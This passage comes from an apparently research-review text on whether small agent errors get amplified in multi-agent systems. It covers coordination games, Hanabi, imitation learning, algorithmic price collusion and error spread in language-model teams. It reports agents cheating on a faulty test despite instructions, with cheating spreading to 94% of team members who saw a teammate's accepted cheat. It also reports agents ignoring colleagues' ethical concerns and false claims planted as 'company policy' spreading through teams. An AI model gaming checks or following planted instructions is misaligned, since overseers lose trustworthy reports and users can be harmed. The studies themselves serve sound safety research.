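An upper limit is less useful than a lower limit for a safety check. Two agents that always play B in the A/B game would get a ratio of 1, the best possible value, because the observer never sees them do better. The method assumes that agents eventually show the full range of outcomes their capabilities allow, but agents stuck in a bad equilibrium do not.

### From nearly aligned agents to a nearly safe group

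Hammond and colleagues argue that alignment is not enough, because even capable, aligned agents with very similar objectives can produce disastrous outcomes. To conclude that a group is nearly safe because each agent is nearly aligned, one has to assume that:

1. a nearly aligned agent loses its person little, given what the others do;
2. small losses of this kind keep the group close to the outcome that exact, fully aligned agents would reach;
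3. that outcome is good for the people;
4. agents that behave well alone also behave well in a group.

The assumption about individual losses holds for skilled agents if their objectives closely match those of the people they act for in every outcome. By the same reasoning as for misjudged payoffs, the person's loss is at most 4K × M_i(1 − IA_i). But the average distance between the objectives can be small even when they differ seriously in one outcome. If distance is a root-mean-square average over 10,000 outcomes, the gap in a single outcome can be 100 times the average.

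The actual outcome stays close to the exact outcome in approximation-stable games with a small Δ, but not in the A/B game with the stray bonus. Smooth games give a weaker guarantee, since they limit the total loss but may allow a large change from the exact outcome. The exact outcome can also be terrible, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Whether the actual outcome is close to the exact one and whether the exact one is good both depend on the game, so testing agents alone cannot establish either.

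The best argument for the inference is that real agents can do things that players in these proofs cannot. They can talk, notice that things are going badly and agree to act differently. If the two agents stuck at B could exchange messages, each would have reason to propose a joint move to A, which would raise its own score from 0.0102 to 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, a binding agreement would be enough to secure cooperation, though talk alone would not.

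Hammond and colleagues also suggest letting one agent act for several people, so that the problem is representing everyone's preferences rather than getting separate agents to cooperate. A single agent serving both passengers could send car 1 to the beachfront and car 2 to the autobahn. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that they almost entirely neglect such benefits of multi-agent systems in their report.

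Some evidence suggests that better models reduce joint failures. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares language models working alone with organisations made up of copies of the same model, on tasks that set business goals against ethical ones. On an ethics scale from 0 to 1, organisations of Claude Opus 4.1 agents scored 0.48 lower than single agents in consulting tasks, 0.15 lower when designing a sepsis treatment policy and 0.14 lower when building a news recommender. With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap shrank to 0.05 in consulting and 0.01 in the sepsis task, but did not change for the news recommender.

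But greater capability does not reliably close the gap. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (*Aligning AI Teams*, 2026) had either a single agent or a team write a program that decides which patients to treat for sepsis. The team had a manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The table shows how teams differed from single agents in the share of sepsis cases caught and in the share of recommended news articles that were not misinformation.

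| Model | Sepsis, percentage points | News, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (most capable) | −59 | −3 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 | −12 to −17 |

Review among the agents did not reliably help. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, notice that it harmed patients and try to fix it. Averaged over the models, the share of cases caught was 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams, but only 4 points higher after Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for those three behaviours. The behaviours explained less of the gap in the news task. In Shen and colleagues' consulting tasks, some agents raised ethical concerns, but the others ignored the concerns and stopped emailing the agents who raised them.

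These results count against the assumption that good behaviour carries over from single agents to groups. They are weaker evidence that interaction amplifies small errors, because neither study measured how large each agent's error was. The sepsis task also set two goals that no program could meet at the same time. Catching 95% of cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, but the $1,000 budget allowed treatment for at most half of the patients with sepsis. A team that missed many cases may therefore have given more weight to the budget.

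Agents may also follow a majority instead of correcting it. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly showed language-model agents the opinions of all the others and asked them to choose between two positions. If m is the share holding the first position minus the share holding the second, an agent chooses the first with a probability of about

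½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))],

where β measures conformity and h the agent's own leaning. With β = 3 and h = 0.4, an agent facing an evenly split group chooses the first position 92% of the time. But a group that starts with nearly everyone holding the second position can stay there for a long time, with about 96% still holding it. For one model, Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of about 100 pairs of opinions allowed groups to get stuck in this way. De Marzo and colleagues call an agent aligned if it follows its own default opinion, which need not be a good one. An agent that abandons that opinion is also making a large change rather than a small error.

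Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, draws on both this experiment and Shen and colleagues' work to argue that alignment has to be established anew at each level of organisation. He concedes that none of the studies he cites shows that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. His claim is right as a general rule, but the structure of a game or an organisation can sometimes provide much of the alignment a group needs. In Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis task, teams performed about as well as single agents when one coder had the authority to fix safety problems anywhere in the program and the manager wrote down the safety requirements for everyone. In the news task, the same combination nearly closed the gap between teams and single agents for every model except Opus 4.6. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) argues that controlling what information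 each agent can see can make a group reliable even when its members are not.

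## Experiments with reinforcement-learning agents

The language-model agents described above brought their habits with them from earlier training. *Reinforcement-learning* agents can form theirs while they interact, by trial and error. In Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, an agent keeps an estimate Q of what each action is worth. After an action earns a reward r, the agent changes that estimate to

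(1 − α)Q + αr,

where the learning rate α sets the weight of the latest reward. If actions also change the situation, the agent adds to r the discounted value of the best action in the next situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes it explores by choosing at random.

When several agents learn together, each agent's estimate of an action's value averages over whatever the other agents were doing when it tried that action. A good action can look bad because the agent tried it while its partner was exploring.

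### Exploration when agents share a reward

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced a standard test of this problem, the *climbing game*. Two agents each choose a, b or c, and both receive the payoff in the table.

| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
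| Agent 1 plays b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 1 plays c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Suppose that both agents have settled on a, and agent 1 then acts randomly in 5% of rounds, choosing each action equally often. A random choice against a earns (11 − 30 + 0)/3, or −6.33 on average, which is 17.33 less than 11. The exploration therefore lowers the average reward by 5% of 17.33, or 0.87. If both agents explore, the average reward is

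0.9025 × 11 + 0.095 × (−6.33) + 0.0025 × (−3.44) = 9.32,

where −3.44 is the average of all nine payoffs. The loss is 1.68, slightly less than twice 0.87, so the losses add rather than multiply.

Each agent forgoes 0.82 per round, given that the other explores. Because both receive the reward, their combined loss is 3.37 and the amplification factor is about 2. By the same arithmetic, n agents that share a reward have a factor of about n when exploration is rare. The factor grows with n only because the same lost reward is counted once for each agent. If the reward belongs to a single owner, the loss is counted once and the factor is about 1.

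Larger teams are also more likely to have at least one agent exploring in a given round. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) gives this probability as 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ for n agents, where ε here is each agent's exploration rate. With ε at 5%, the probability is 10% for two agents and 64% for 20.

Exploration can do more lasting harm while the agents are still learning. Against a partner that chooses at random, agent 1 earns an average of −6.33 from a, −5.67 from b and 1.67 from c, so it learns to prefer c. In Claus and Boutilier's experiment, both agents almost always started by choosing c and explored less over time. Agent 1 switched to b, which earns 6 against c, and agent 2 followed, which raised the reward to 7. They stayed on b because if only one of them tried a, it would get −30.

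How often the agents explore determines when each of these moves becomes attractive. If they explore by choosing uniformly at random, agent 1 earns an average of 6 − 11.67ε from b and 5 − 3.33ε from c while its partner is on c, so it prefers b only when its partner explores less than 12% of the time. Agent 2 follows it to b only when agent 1 explores less than about 8% of the time. When both explore 5% of the time, they try a together about once in 3,600 rounds, but one of them tries it alone about once in 31, so their estimates of a's value stay very low.

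The pair ends up with 7 instead of 11, although neither agent is making an error by then, since the final state is an exact equilibrium, as in the job-scheduling example. But the exploration that led the agents there was not a small error, because nearly all of their choices were random at first. Once both agents choose a, one agent would have to explore more than 58% of the time before c looked better to the other.

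A harsher penalty lowers that threshold. If the two payoffs of −30 were −633, exploration of 5% would be enough to make c look as good as a. But each agent would then give up about 10 of its reward of 11 per round by exploring, so this would not be a small error either. The stag hunters described earlier are a better example of amplification, since they lost their good equilibrium while giving up less than 4% of their payoff.

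Seeing the partner's actions helps little. Claus and Boutilier also tested agents that learned the value of every pair of actions. Such an agent can learn that both agents playing a pays 11, but it still judges a by how often its partner has played a. In another of their games, two pairs of actions pay 10, a safe pair pays 2, and agents are penalized if they mismatch the two better options. The larger the penalty, the more often both kinds of agent settled on the safe pair.

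Most remedies make agents give less weight to bad outcomes, on the assumption that a partner's exploration caused them. Matignon and colleagues compared several in 500 trials each, after tuning each method for its best performance. The table shows how often both agents learned to play a. In the version with one random payoff, the payoff when both play b is 14 or 0 with equal probability.

| Method | Treatment of bad outcomes | Fixed payoffs | One random payoff | All payoffs random |
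|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | Counts them fully | 16% | not tested | not tested |
| Distributed Q-learning | Ignores them | 100% | 7% | not tested |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | Learns from them more slowly | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Recursive FMQ | Weighs the best reward by how often it occurs | 100% | 100% | 58% |

An agent that ignores bad outcomes counts the 14 but not the zeros, so it prefers b to a. Optimism therefore works well only if the agent can tell its partner's exploration from bad luck.

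The problem persists in modern systems. A common design trains the agents with a central critic, a program that evaluates their actions jointly. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that in the climbing game a central critic gives the agents the same average learning signal as separate critics would. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a small grid world in which the best meeting point is next to squares with a penalty of −10. Ordinary learners often settle for a worse but safer point, and the paper proposes optimistic updates as a remedy. In *Action-Graph Policies* (2026), all the standard methods tested succeeded much less often once clashing actions carried a penalty. The paper's own method avoided this by letting each agent's choice depend on the others' choices at the moment of acting.

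### Partners that trained apart

Agents can also learn to work together almost perfectly but do badly with partners they didn't train with. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see one another's cards but not their own, and can give only a limited number of hints. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents by *self-play*, in which an agent trains with a copy of itself, and varied the neural network design and the random numbers used in training. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their own training partners but only 2.52 with one another.

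Each agent makes a large error with an unfamiliar partner, even though it falls only about one point short of a perfect score with its own. An agent's error is the payoff it forgoes with the partner it actually has. A copy of the unfamiliar partner would score about 24 in the agent's place, so the agent forgoes at least 21 points. This is therefore not a case of interaction magnifying a small error. Clashing conventions cause the error. One agent in the experiment hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

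Hu and colleagues use a simpler game to explain the problem. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Self-play leads each agent to one of the nine, so two agents that trained separately match only one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. When they fail to match, each misses a reward of 1 that it could have earned by choosing the other's lever, so the amplification factor is 1.

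The solution is to choose the lever with a reward of 0.9, because it is the only one strangers can single out. An agent that does this scores 0.1 less with its own partner but 0.79 more with a stranger. Hu and colleagues' method, *other-play*, leads agents to this choice by randomly relabelling equivalent options during training. In Hanabi, it shuffles the colours separately for each player, so the players can't agree on a secret meaning for a colour such as blue.

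Other-play raised the average score with unfamiliar partners from 2.52 to 15.32. When agents also learned to predict which of their cards were playable, the average reached 22.07. Twenty members of a board-game club averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent.

The problem can be worse with three players. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that other-play agents scored 23.98 with their own partners but 17.36 in mixed groups. The paper's method trains agents to interpret a partner's moves as if the partner had followed a fixed reference strategy, which discourages private codes. Agents trained with the simplest form of this method scored 20.52 with their own partners, about 3.5 points lower than other-play agents, and 20.41 in mixed groups, about 3 points higher.

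More recent methods nearly eliminate the gap between separate training runs, but this does not guarantee success with other kinds of partner. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) tested agents by pairing them with a Hanabi bot that follows human players' conventions. They also had language models write programs that play the game without further help from the models.

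| Agent | Own partner | Partner from a separate run | Bot with human conventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 3.96 |
| Self-play that rewards random choices | 24.48 | 24.43 | 4.41 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 14.87 |
| Same, with the conventions described in words | 21.81 | 20.80 | 20.25 |
| Self-play guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.97 |

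The second row shows that agreement between training runs is weak evidence of an ability to cooperate. Those agents lost almost no points when paired with one another, yet scored 4.41 with a bot that gets 21.05 when it plays with itself. Chirra and colleagues score a game as zero if the players lose all their lives, so a few misunderstandings can erase a game's points, which partly explains the low averages.

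Programs written by language models also did well in Overcooked V2, a cooking game. In one kitchen, ordinary self-play agents scored 145 with their own partners and −81 with others, while programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 174 and 172. The models may share habits from their training data that help their programs choose the same conventions. Memorised solutions are unlikely to fully explain the results, because GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the game's six standard kitchens and its programs still beat every earlier method tested. If shared habits help, their effect is the opposite of that of the investors' shared mood described earlier, because here agents do better when they tend towards the same choices.

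In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026), Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues tested more directly whether interaction magnifies small differences. They trained other-play agents for the cooperative card game Yokai with 22 versions of the same software, which differed in details such as the learning-rate schedule and the initial settings of the network. They dropped the 11 versions that performed poorly even with their own partners. Among the rest, agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from another, a difference well within the margin of error. Interaction therefore did not magnify these small differences, at least in this game and with this method. Larger differences did matter in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), where agents trained by most methods did much worse when paired with agents trained by another method.

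### Imitating a group that works well

Agents can avoid much of the trial and error by copying others that already coordinate well. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) considers a program, such as a navigation app, that recommends actions to a group and learns from the recommendations of an earlier, expert system. The paper shows that even if the program copies that system perfectly, agents may still have a strong reason to deviate from its recommendations.

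Two measures compare the new program with the expert. The *value gap* is how much worse off an agent is under the new program than under the expert if everyone follows the recommendations. The *regret gap* is how much more an agent could gain by deviating from the new program's recommendations than from the expert's.

For example, suppose a trip has 100 steps and a driver who follows the recommendations gets 0 at every step. If a driver left the recommended route at the first step, the expert would redirect the other traffic so that the driver still got 0. Nobody left the route in the demonstrations, so they don't show how the expert would respond, and the new program might redirect the traffic in a way that gives the driver 1 at each of the remaining 99 steps. The value gap is zero, but the regret gap is 99. Tang and colleagues prove that the regret gap can grow in proportion to the number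 of steps H even if the new program copies the expert exactly in every situation that occurs, so more demonstrations of the same kind would not help.

To limit the gap, the program needs information about situations that arise only when someone deviates. Let ε be the program's average copying error, u the most that a single deviating step can change an agent's later payoff under the expert, and β the smallest share of time that the expert spends in any situation. Leaving out constant factors, the bounds are:

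| Method | What it requires | Largest regret gap |
|---|---|---|
| Direct copying | Demonstrations of every situation | εuH/β |
| MALICE | Demonstrations of every situation | εuH |
| BLADES | An expert that answers questions | εuH |

MALICE gives more weight to situations that deviations would make common. BLADES simulates deviations and asks the expert what it would recommend. With ε at 0.0001, u at 1, H at 100 and β at 0.001, the bound is 10 for direct copying and 0.01 for MALICE and BLADES. Tang and colleagues also prove that each method does as badly as its bound allows in some games, up to constant factors. Practice in the environment alone does not remove the factor of 1/β, although it does remove a similar accumulation of errors when a single agent learns by imitation.

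If everybody follows the recommendations, exact copying causes no loss. But the driver in the example forgoes 99 by obeying, so the state is far from an equilibrium even though the copying error is zero. The case therefore does not qualify as one of small error, because copying error and forgone payoff are different quantities. It also does not necessarily involve a social loss, since the deviating driver gains and the effect on the others depends on the game. The theorem does show that a developer cannot infer from accurate imitation that agents will have no reason to deviate.

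In *Learning Equilibria from Data*, Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) prove that a learner with only fixed demonstrations always depends on how well those demonstrations cover possible deviations. They also give two methods that let the learner question the expert. If the learner can also compute best responses, the number of questions needed to reach an ε-equilibrium grows at most as 1/ε⁴. Otherwise, it grows at most as 1/ε⁸. Halving the permitted error, ε, may therefore take 16 or 256 times as many questions, respectively.

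*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with a game in which one agent can lead the other into a situation the experts almost never enter. The learner cannot know how to play there, so the other agent can exploit it. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) identifies a more favourable case, in which each expert's action is best whatever the others do. Copying the experts directly can then produce a good approximate equilibrium. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) measures coverage by the features of situations rather than by the situations themselves, so demonstrations can inform play in an unfamiliar situation if it resembles familiar ones.

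### Pricing agents that learn to charge more

In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported that two Q-learning programs, each setting one firm's price, learned to charge well above the competitive level without communicating. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs. Each program chooses among 15 prices after seeing both firms' previous prices. A unit costs 1 to make, and a firm that charges p while its rival charges r sells

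exp((2 − p)/0.25) / (exp((2 − p)/0.25) + exp((2 − r)/0.25) + 1).

If the firms competed only once, the equilibrium price would be about 1.473, while a monopolist would charge 1.925. The pairs of agents learned to charge about 1.775 on average, two thirds of the way from the first price to the second. The figures in the table are calculated from these prices, using the demand formula and the standard measure of customers' benefit for this type of demand.

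| Price | Profit per firm | Customers' benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 (competitive) | 0.223 | 0.715 | 1.161 |
| 1.775 (learned) | 0.322 | 0.445 | 1.089 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 0.337 | 0.327 | 1.002 |

The firms' customers lose more from the high price than the firms gain. Whether the high price is an amplified error depends on why the programs keep it high, and economists disagree about that.

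Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish undercutting. When they forced one program to lower its price for a single period, the other lowered its price too, and then both returned to the high price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same response, and the price cut was unprofitable in 92% of their pairs. But when they forced one program to *raise* its price, its rival also responded with a cut in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. In 914 pairs, the programs returned to the same prices or cycle of prices from every possible starting point. These pairs would return after any disturbance, so a return to high prices after a cut is no evidence that the programs learned to punish cuts.

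The programs also failed to respond to a real threat. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired them with an opponent that charged a high price until it was undercut, then charged the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77% of the programs had undercut it. When programs from different pairs competed without further learning, their prices exceeded the competitive level by 80% less. The high price seems to depend on behavior that two particular programs learned together, much like the private codes of Hanabi partners. Calvano and colleagues found that programs that keep learning can partly restore high prices with a new rival, but only after tens of thousands of periods.

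The size of the programs' errors depends on which deviations are counted. Calvano and colleagues put the average loss at 0.2%, apparently by checking whether a program could gain by changing one price and then continuing as before. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso computed the best complete plan against each rival's fixed behaviour and found that it would raise profits by 17.5% on average. In five pairs trained until their behaviour was stable, as in the original experiment, the gain was 10.4%. A best response in a repeated game is a complete plan, so the larger figures are the right measure of forgone payoff, and by that measure the errors are not small.

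At the average learned price, 17.5% of profit is about 0.056 per firm, or 0.113 for both. The total benefit to firms and customers is 0.072 lower than under competitive pricing, so the amplification factor is about 0.6. It is below 1 because much of what a deviating firm could gain would come from its rival. Counting only the customers' loss of 0.270 gives a factor of 2.4. Using the one-period figure of 0.2% instead of 17.5% would raise the factor based on total benefit to about 56, so a narrow test of each agent's choices can make a case look like extreme amplification.

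It is also unclear whether firms that made no errors would have charged less. Suppose both firms charge the monopoly price and threaten to charge the competitive price forever if the other undercuts. The best undercut earns about 0.412 once and 0.223 in every later period. At the experiment's discount factor of 0.95, that is worth 4.65, compared with 6.75 for keeping the price high. Two firms that made no errors could therefore sustain an even higher price than the programs did. The errors made the outcome much worse only if such firms would have chosen the competitive equilibrium instead.

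Several studies support the view that high prices come from incomplete learning. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin (2023) attribute them to imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated strategy. An ordinary Q-learning program updates its estimate only for the price it charged. If it tried undercutting at a bad moment and rarely tries again, it may never correct that estimate. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes (2024) showed that programs that ignore future profits reach competitive prices if they also learn what every other price would have earned. Such programs cannot be deterring rivals or responding to threats, so when they do charge high prices, there must be another cause.

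Interaction can help preserve such errors. Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza found that the programs' estimates become correlated because both programs' estimates depend on the pair of prices charged. This correlation can keep prices high without punishment. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased the number of available prices from 15 to 200, the average price fell from 64% to 23% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. They explain that the same amount of exploration then had to cover far more situations.

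Strategy and incomplete learning may each raise profits above competitive levels, under different conditions. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated informed traders that use reinforcement learning, and found that the traders earned such profits in two ways. In some markets, the traders learned to punish aggressive trading after seeing the price move. In markets with more random trading, this punishment was harder to sustain, but a shared bias in learning still kept the traders from competing fully.

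*Learning to Charge More* proves that Q-learning firms keep prices high under certain conditions, for any number of firms and any finite set of prices, and gives a lower bound on the probability that such prices emerge. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that neural-network programs sometimes learn collusive strategies faster than Q-learning programs do. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found evidence against a punishment strategy only in the simpler Q-learning programs, so their evidence does not show what neural networks learn.

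A firm may also prefer a program that learns badly. In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2023), two firms first choose how much their programs will explore, and the programs then compete. In every equilibrium of that choice, both firms earn more than they would at the equilibrium of a single round. If a program's failure to find a profitable price cut raises its owner's profit, the owner has not made a mistake by choosing that program. In simulations, the firms tended to choose more exploration than was best for their joint profit.

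Evidence from real markets is consistent with interaction playing a role in higher prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins in local two-firm markets rose when both firms used pricing software, but not when only one did. That study does not show what kind of learning, if any, the software used. According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), there is no evidence that Q-learning is widely used to set prices. Programs that follow fixed rules or use the same AI model can also raise prices. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) distinguishes sellers that learn independently from those that share a model, whose prices move together because they come from the same source.

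## Error spread in teams of language-model agents

Language-model agents in a team read one another's plans, code and notes, so a mistake can pass directly from one agent to the next, whereas pricing programs influence one another only through the market. It takes some care to tell whether a team makes mistakes worse or just has more of them.

### Accumulation along a chain

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single wrong step spoils the result. If the errors are independent, the chance that every step succeeds is 0.99^100, or about 37%. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) use this calculation to argue that better models alone will not make long tasks reliable. Even if each step were 99.9% reliable, about one task in ten would fail.

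Errors here accumulate without being amplified, as in the earlier example of ten agents working separately. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* proves that a team with n independent subtasks is at most n times as likely to fail as one agent with one subtask. An agent that did all 100 steps alone would also succeed 37% of the time, so the number of agents sharing the work makes no difference. Interaction matters only if an error at one step makes later errors larger or more likely.

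### When errors die out and when they grow

A simple model describes each agent's error as a number. In each round, agent i takes on a multiple m_ij of agent j's error and adds a new error u_i of its own:

e_i(t + 1) = Σ m_ij × e_j(t) + u_i

The multiple is below 1 if agent i tends to correct what it receives and above 1 if it builds on the mistake. Together the multiples form a matrix. An eigenvalue of this matrix is a factor by which it multiplies some pattern of errors without changing the pattern's proportions, and the largest eigenvalue determines what happens in the long run. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) gives the standard result that an initial error fades if the largest eigenvalue is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

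For example, a planner, a coder and a tester might work in a loop. The coder takes on 1.5 times the error in the planner's plan, the tester takes on 1.2 times the coder's error, and the planner takes on half of the tester's error when it revises the plan using the tester's report. An error of 1 in the plan becomes 1.5 in the code, 1.8 in the report and 0.9 in the new plan. The error shrinks by 10% on each trip around the loop, even though two of the three agents increase it. The largest eigenvalue is the cube root of 1.5 × 1.2 × 0.5, or 0.97, because a full trip takes three rounds.

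| Multiple of the tester's error that the planner takes on | Largest eigenvalue | Initial error of 1 after ten trips | Tester's long-run error if each agent adds 0.01 per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 1.03 | 2.2 | grows without limit |

If the agents keep making small new errors, the total error can grow large even when the eigenvalue is below 1. When the planner's multiple is 0.5, the tester's error settles at 40 times the error each agent adds per round. A slightly more sceptical planner, with a multiple of 0.4, would reduce the tester's error by almost two thirds.

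The eigenvalue is a poor guide to short runs. In a one-way chain it is always 0, because no error can return to where it started. But in such a chain of ten agents, where each passes on 1.5 times the error it receives, an error of 1 at the start becomes 38 by the end. Jamshidi also states that the error after t rounds is at most its initial size times the eigenvalue to the power t. The loop above is a counterexample, because its error after two rounds is 1.8 and this limit would be 0.93. Many teams of language-model agents run for only a few rounds, so early growth can matter more than long-run growth.

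Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, use a related test. An agent that repeats a false statement has a probability β of passing it to each agent that reads its output, and an agent that has adopted the statement drops it with probability δ per round. The statement should spread at first if β times the largest eigenvalue of the network exceeds δ. For a one-way chain of five agents that product is 0, so the test predicts no spread. In the experiment, however, a meaningless code word planted in such a chain reached 92% of the agents. Because the code word had no meaning, this result measured copying rather than belief in anything false.

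Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, avoid the problem by following a run from beginning to end. They treat each agent's turn as a separate point, multiply the effects along each path from the error to the final answer, and add the products. Because every run ends, the sum is finite however large the effects are.

### What happens to a planted error

Researchers use "amplification" for several quantities, only some of which involve a comparison with a single agent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports no amplification factor but compares agents in a team with agents working alone.

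| Study | What it measures | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Change in the final output relative to a planted error | The same team without the error |
| Xie and colleagues | Share of agents that adopt a planted statement | The one agent that started with it |
| Jamshidi | Rate of false claims in the last round divided by the rate in the first | The same team in its first round |
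| Kim and colleagues | The team's failure rate divided by a single agent's | A single agent with the same computing budget |
| Vaid | How often agents cheat after seeing a teammate cheat | Agents that work alone or have no cheat to copy |

None of these is the amplification factor used for the A/B game, because none measures what an agent forgoes through its own error.

Yu and colleagues ran each team twice on the same question, once normally and once with an error added to what one or more agents read. A separate language model scored how much each agent's input and output had changed, for example in factual accuracy or relevance. The researchers then estimated how incoming errors combine at each agent and how the agent responds to them. They multiplied these estimates along the paths between agents to predict how the errors would affect the final answer.

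The tests covered six team designs with three Qwen models. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects averaged 0.84, where 1 means that the method put every case in the right order. A regression that related the planted error directly to the final answer averaged 0.47. The method was much less successful at predicting the size of the effects. Its average error was 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 for the regression. Knowing a team's structure therefore helps identify the most vulnerable cases, but does little to help predict how bad the damage will be.

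The planted errors lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average when only one agent received them, and by 16 to 27 points when all the agents received the same error. In one team, where every agent could read every other agent's work, the shared error lowered accuracy from 38% to 8%. If every agent reads the same faulty document, the error can lower accuracy without passing from one agent to another.

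Xie and colleagues seem to find the opposite. A single false statement reached every agent in five of the six agent frameworks they tested, and 89% of agents in the sixth. But the teams had only three or four agents. The statement was an outdated notice that a data source had moved, and it was in the standing instructions of the agent that began the work. That agent was hardly making an error by trusting its own instructions, and its teammates had little reason to doubt it.

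When Xie and colleagues put a false claim in an ordinary message without special framing, it rarely affected the final product. The main exception was one framework working on multi-step mathematics, where the claim affected the final product in 47% of tasks. Presenting the claim as company policy, which is an attack rather than an error, made it spread far more often.

How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. In two frameworks in which a central agent directs the others, a statement planted in the central agent reached every agent, while one planted in another agent reached only 10% of the team in one framework and 16% in the other.

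Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct as work builds on them. This is plausible, but their evidence is weak. They report that a correction at step 2 came after 1.0 corrupted rounds on average, while a correction at step 6 came after 3.9. The number of corrupted rounds would rise with delay even if late corrections worked as well as early ones.

Jamshidi studied both spontaneous errors and deliberate attacks. Six agents using models from three companies answered factual questions and read one another's answers over five rounds. Without an attack, discussion slightly reduced the agents' errors, and the rate of false claims in the last round was 0.94 times the rate in the first. The rate rose by 12% to 45% when an attacker planted false claims or corrupted the program that checked them. In a ring of agents under attack, it rose by 18% even though the agents' multiples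 summed to only 0.86 per agent on average. Errors can therefore grow for a few rounds even when they should fade according to the usual rule of thumb.

### Teams compared with single agents

A team can correct some of its errors and still do worse than one agent with the same resources. Kim and colleagues made this comparison for 260 combinations of model, task and team design, using models from 2025. By their task-level measure, teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. The larger figures mentioned earlier, 17.2 and 4.4, are estimates of the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on an analysis of the text that agents produced.

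The 17.2 is hard to interpret as errors spreading between agents, because the agents in that design never exchange messages. A program joins their answers without comparing them. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency, the text-based figure had no significant relation to success.

The average also hides large differences between tasks. The table gives the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, calculated from the reported success rates.

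| Task | Single agent's success rate | Separate agents | Agents with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Web research | 32% | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| Office tasks | 63% | 1.19 | 1.02 |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| Fixing software | 52% | 1.16 | 1.03 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 1.92 | 1.66 |

Teams did well at financial analysis because the work is easy to divide. One agent can read news while another reads company filings, and a coordinator can combine what they find. Making an object in Minecraft requires a short sequence of moves, each depending on the last. One team assigned an agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to make the object, although only the third job was necessary.

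Kim and colleagues gave each team the same total budget as a single agent, so every message left less for the task. This is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to use a team, but it doesn't separate the effect of spreading errors from the loss due to divided effort. The Minecraft result seems to come mainly from divided effort.

### Cheating that spreads

The best evidence that interaction changes how language-model agents behave concerns cheating. Vaid asked agents, all running on GPT-5.6 Luna, to write programs that would be checked by a set of tests, one of which was faulty. A correct program would fail that test, and an honest agent could either accept the failure or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the test, but 7% of agents working alone did so anyway. In teams, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a shared record in which a teammate's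 cheat was marked as accepted, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

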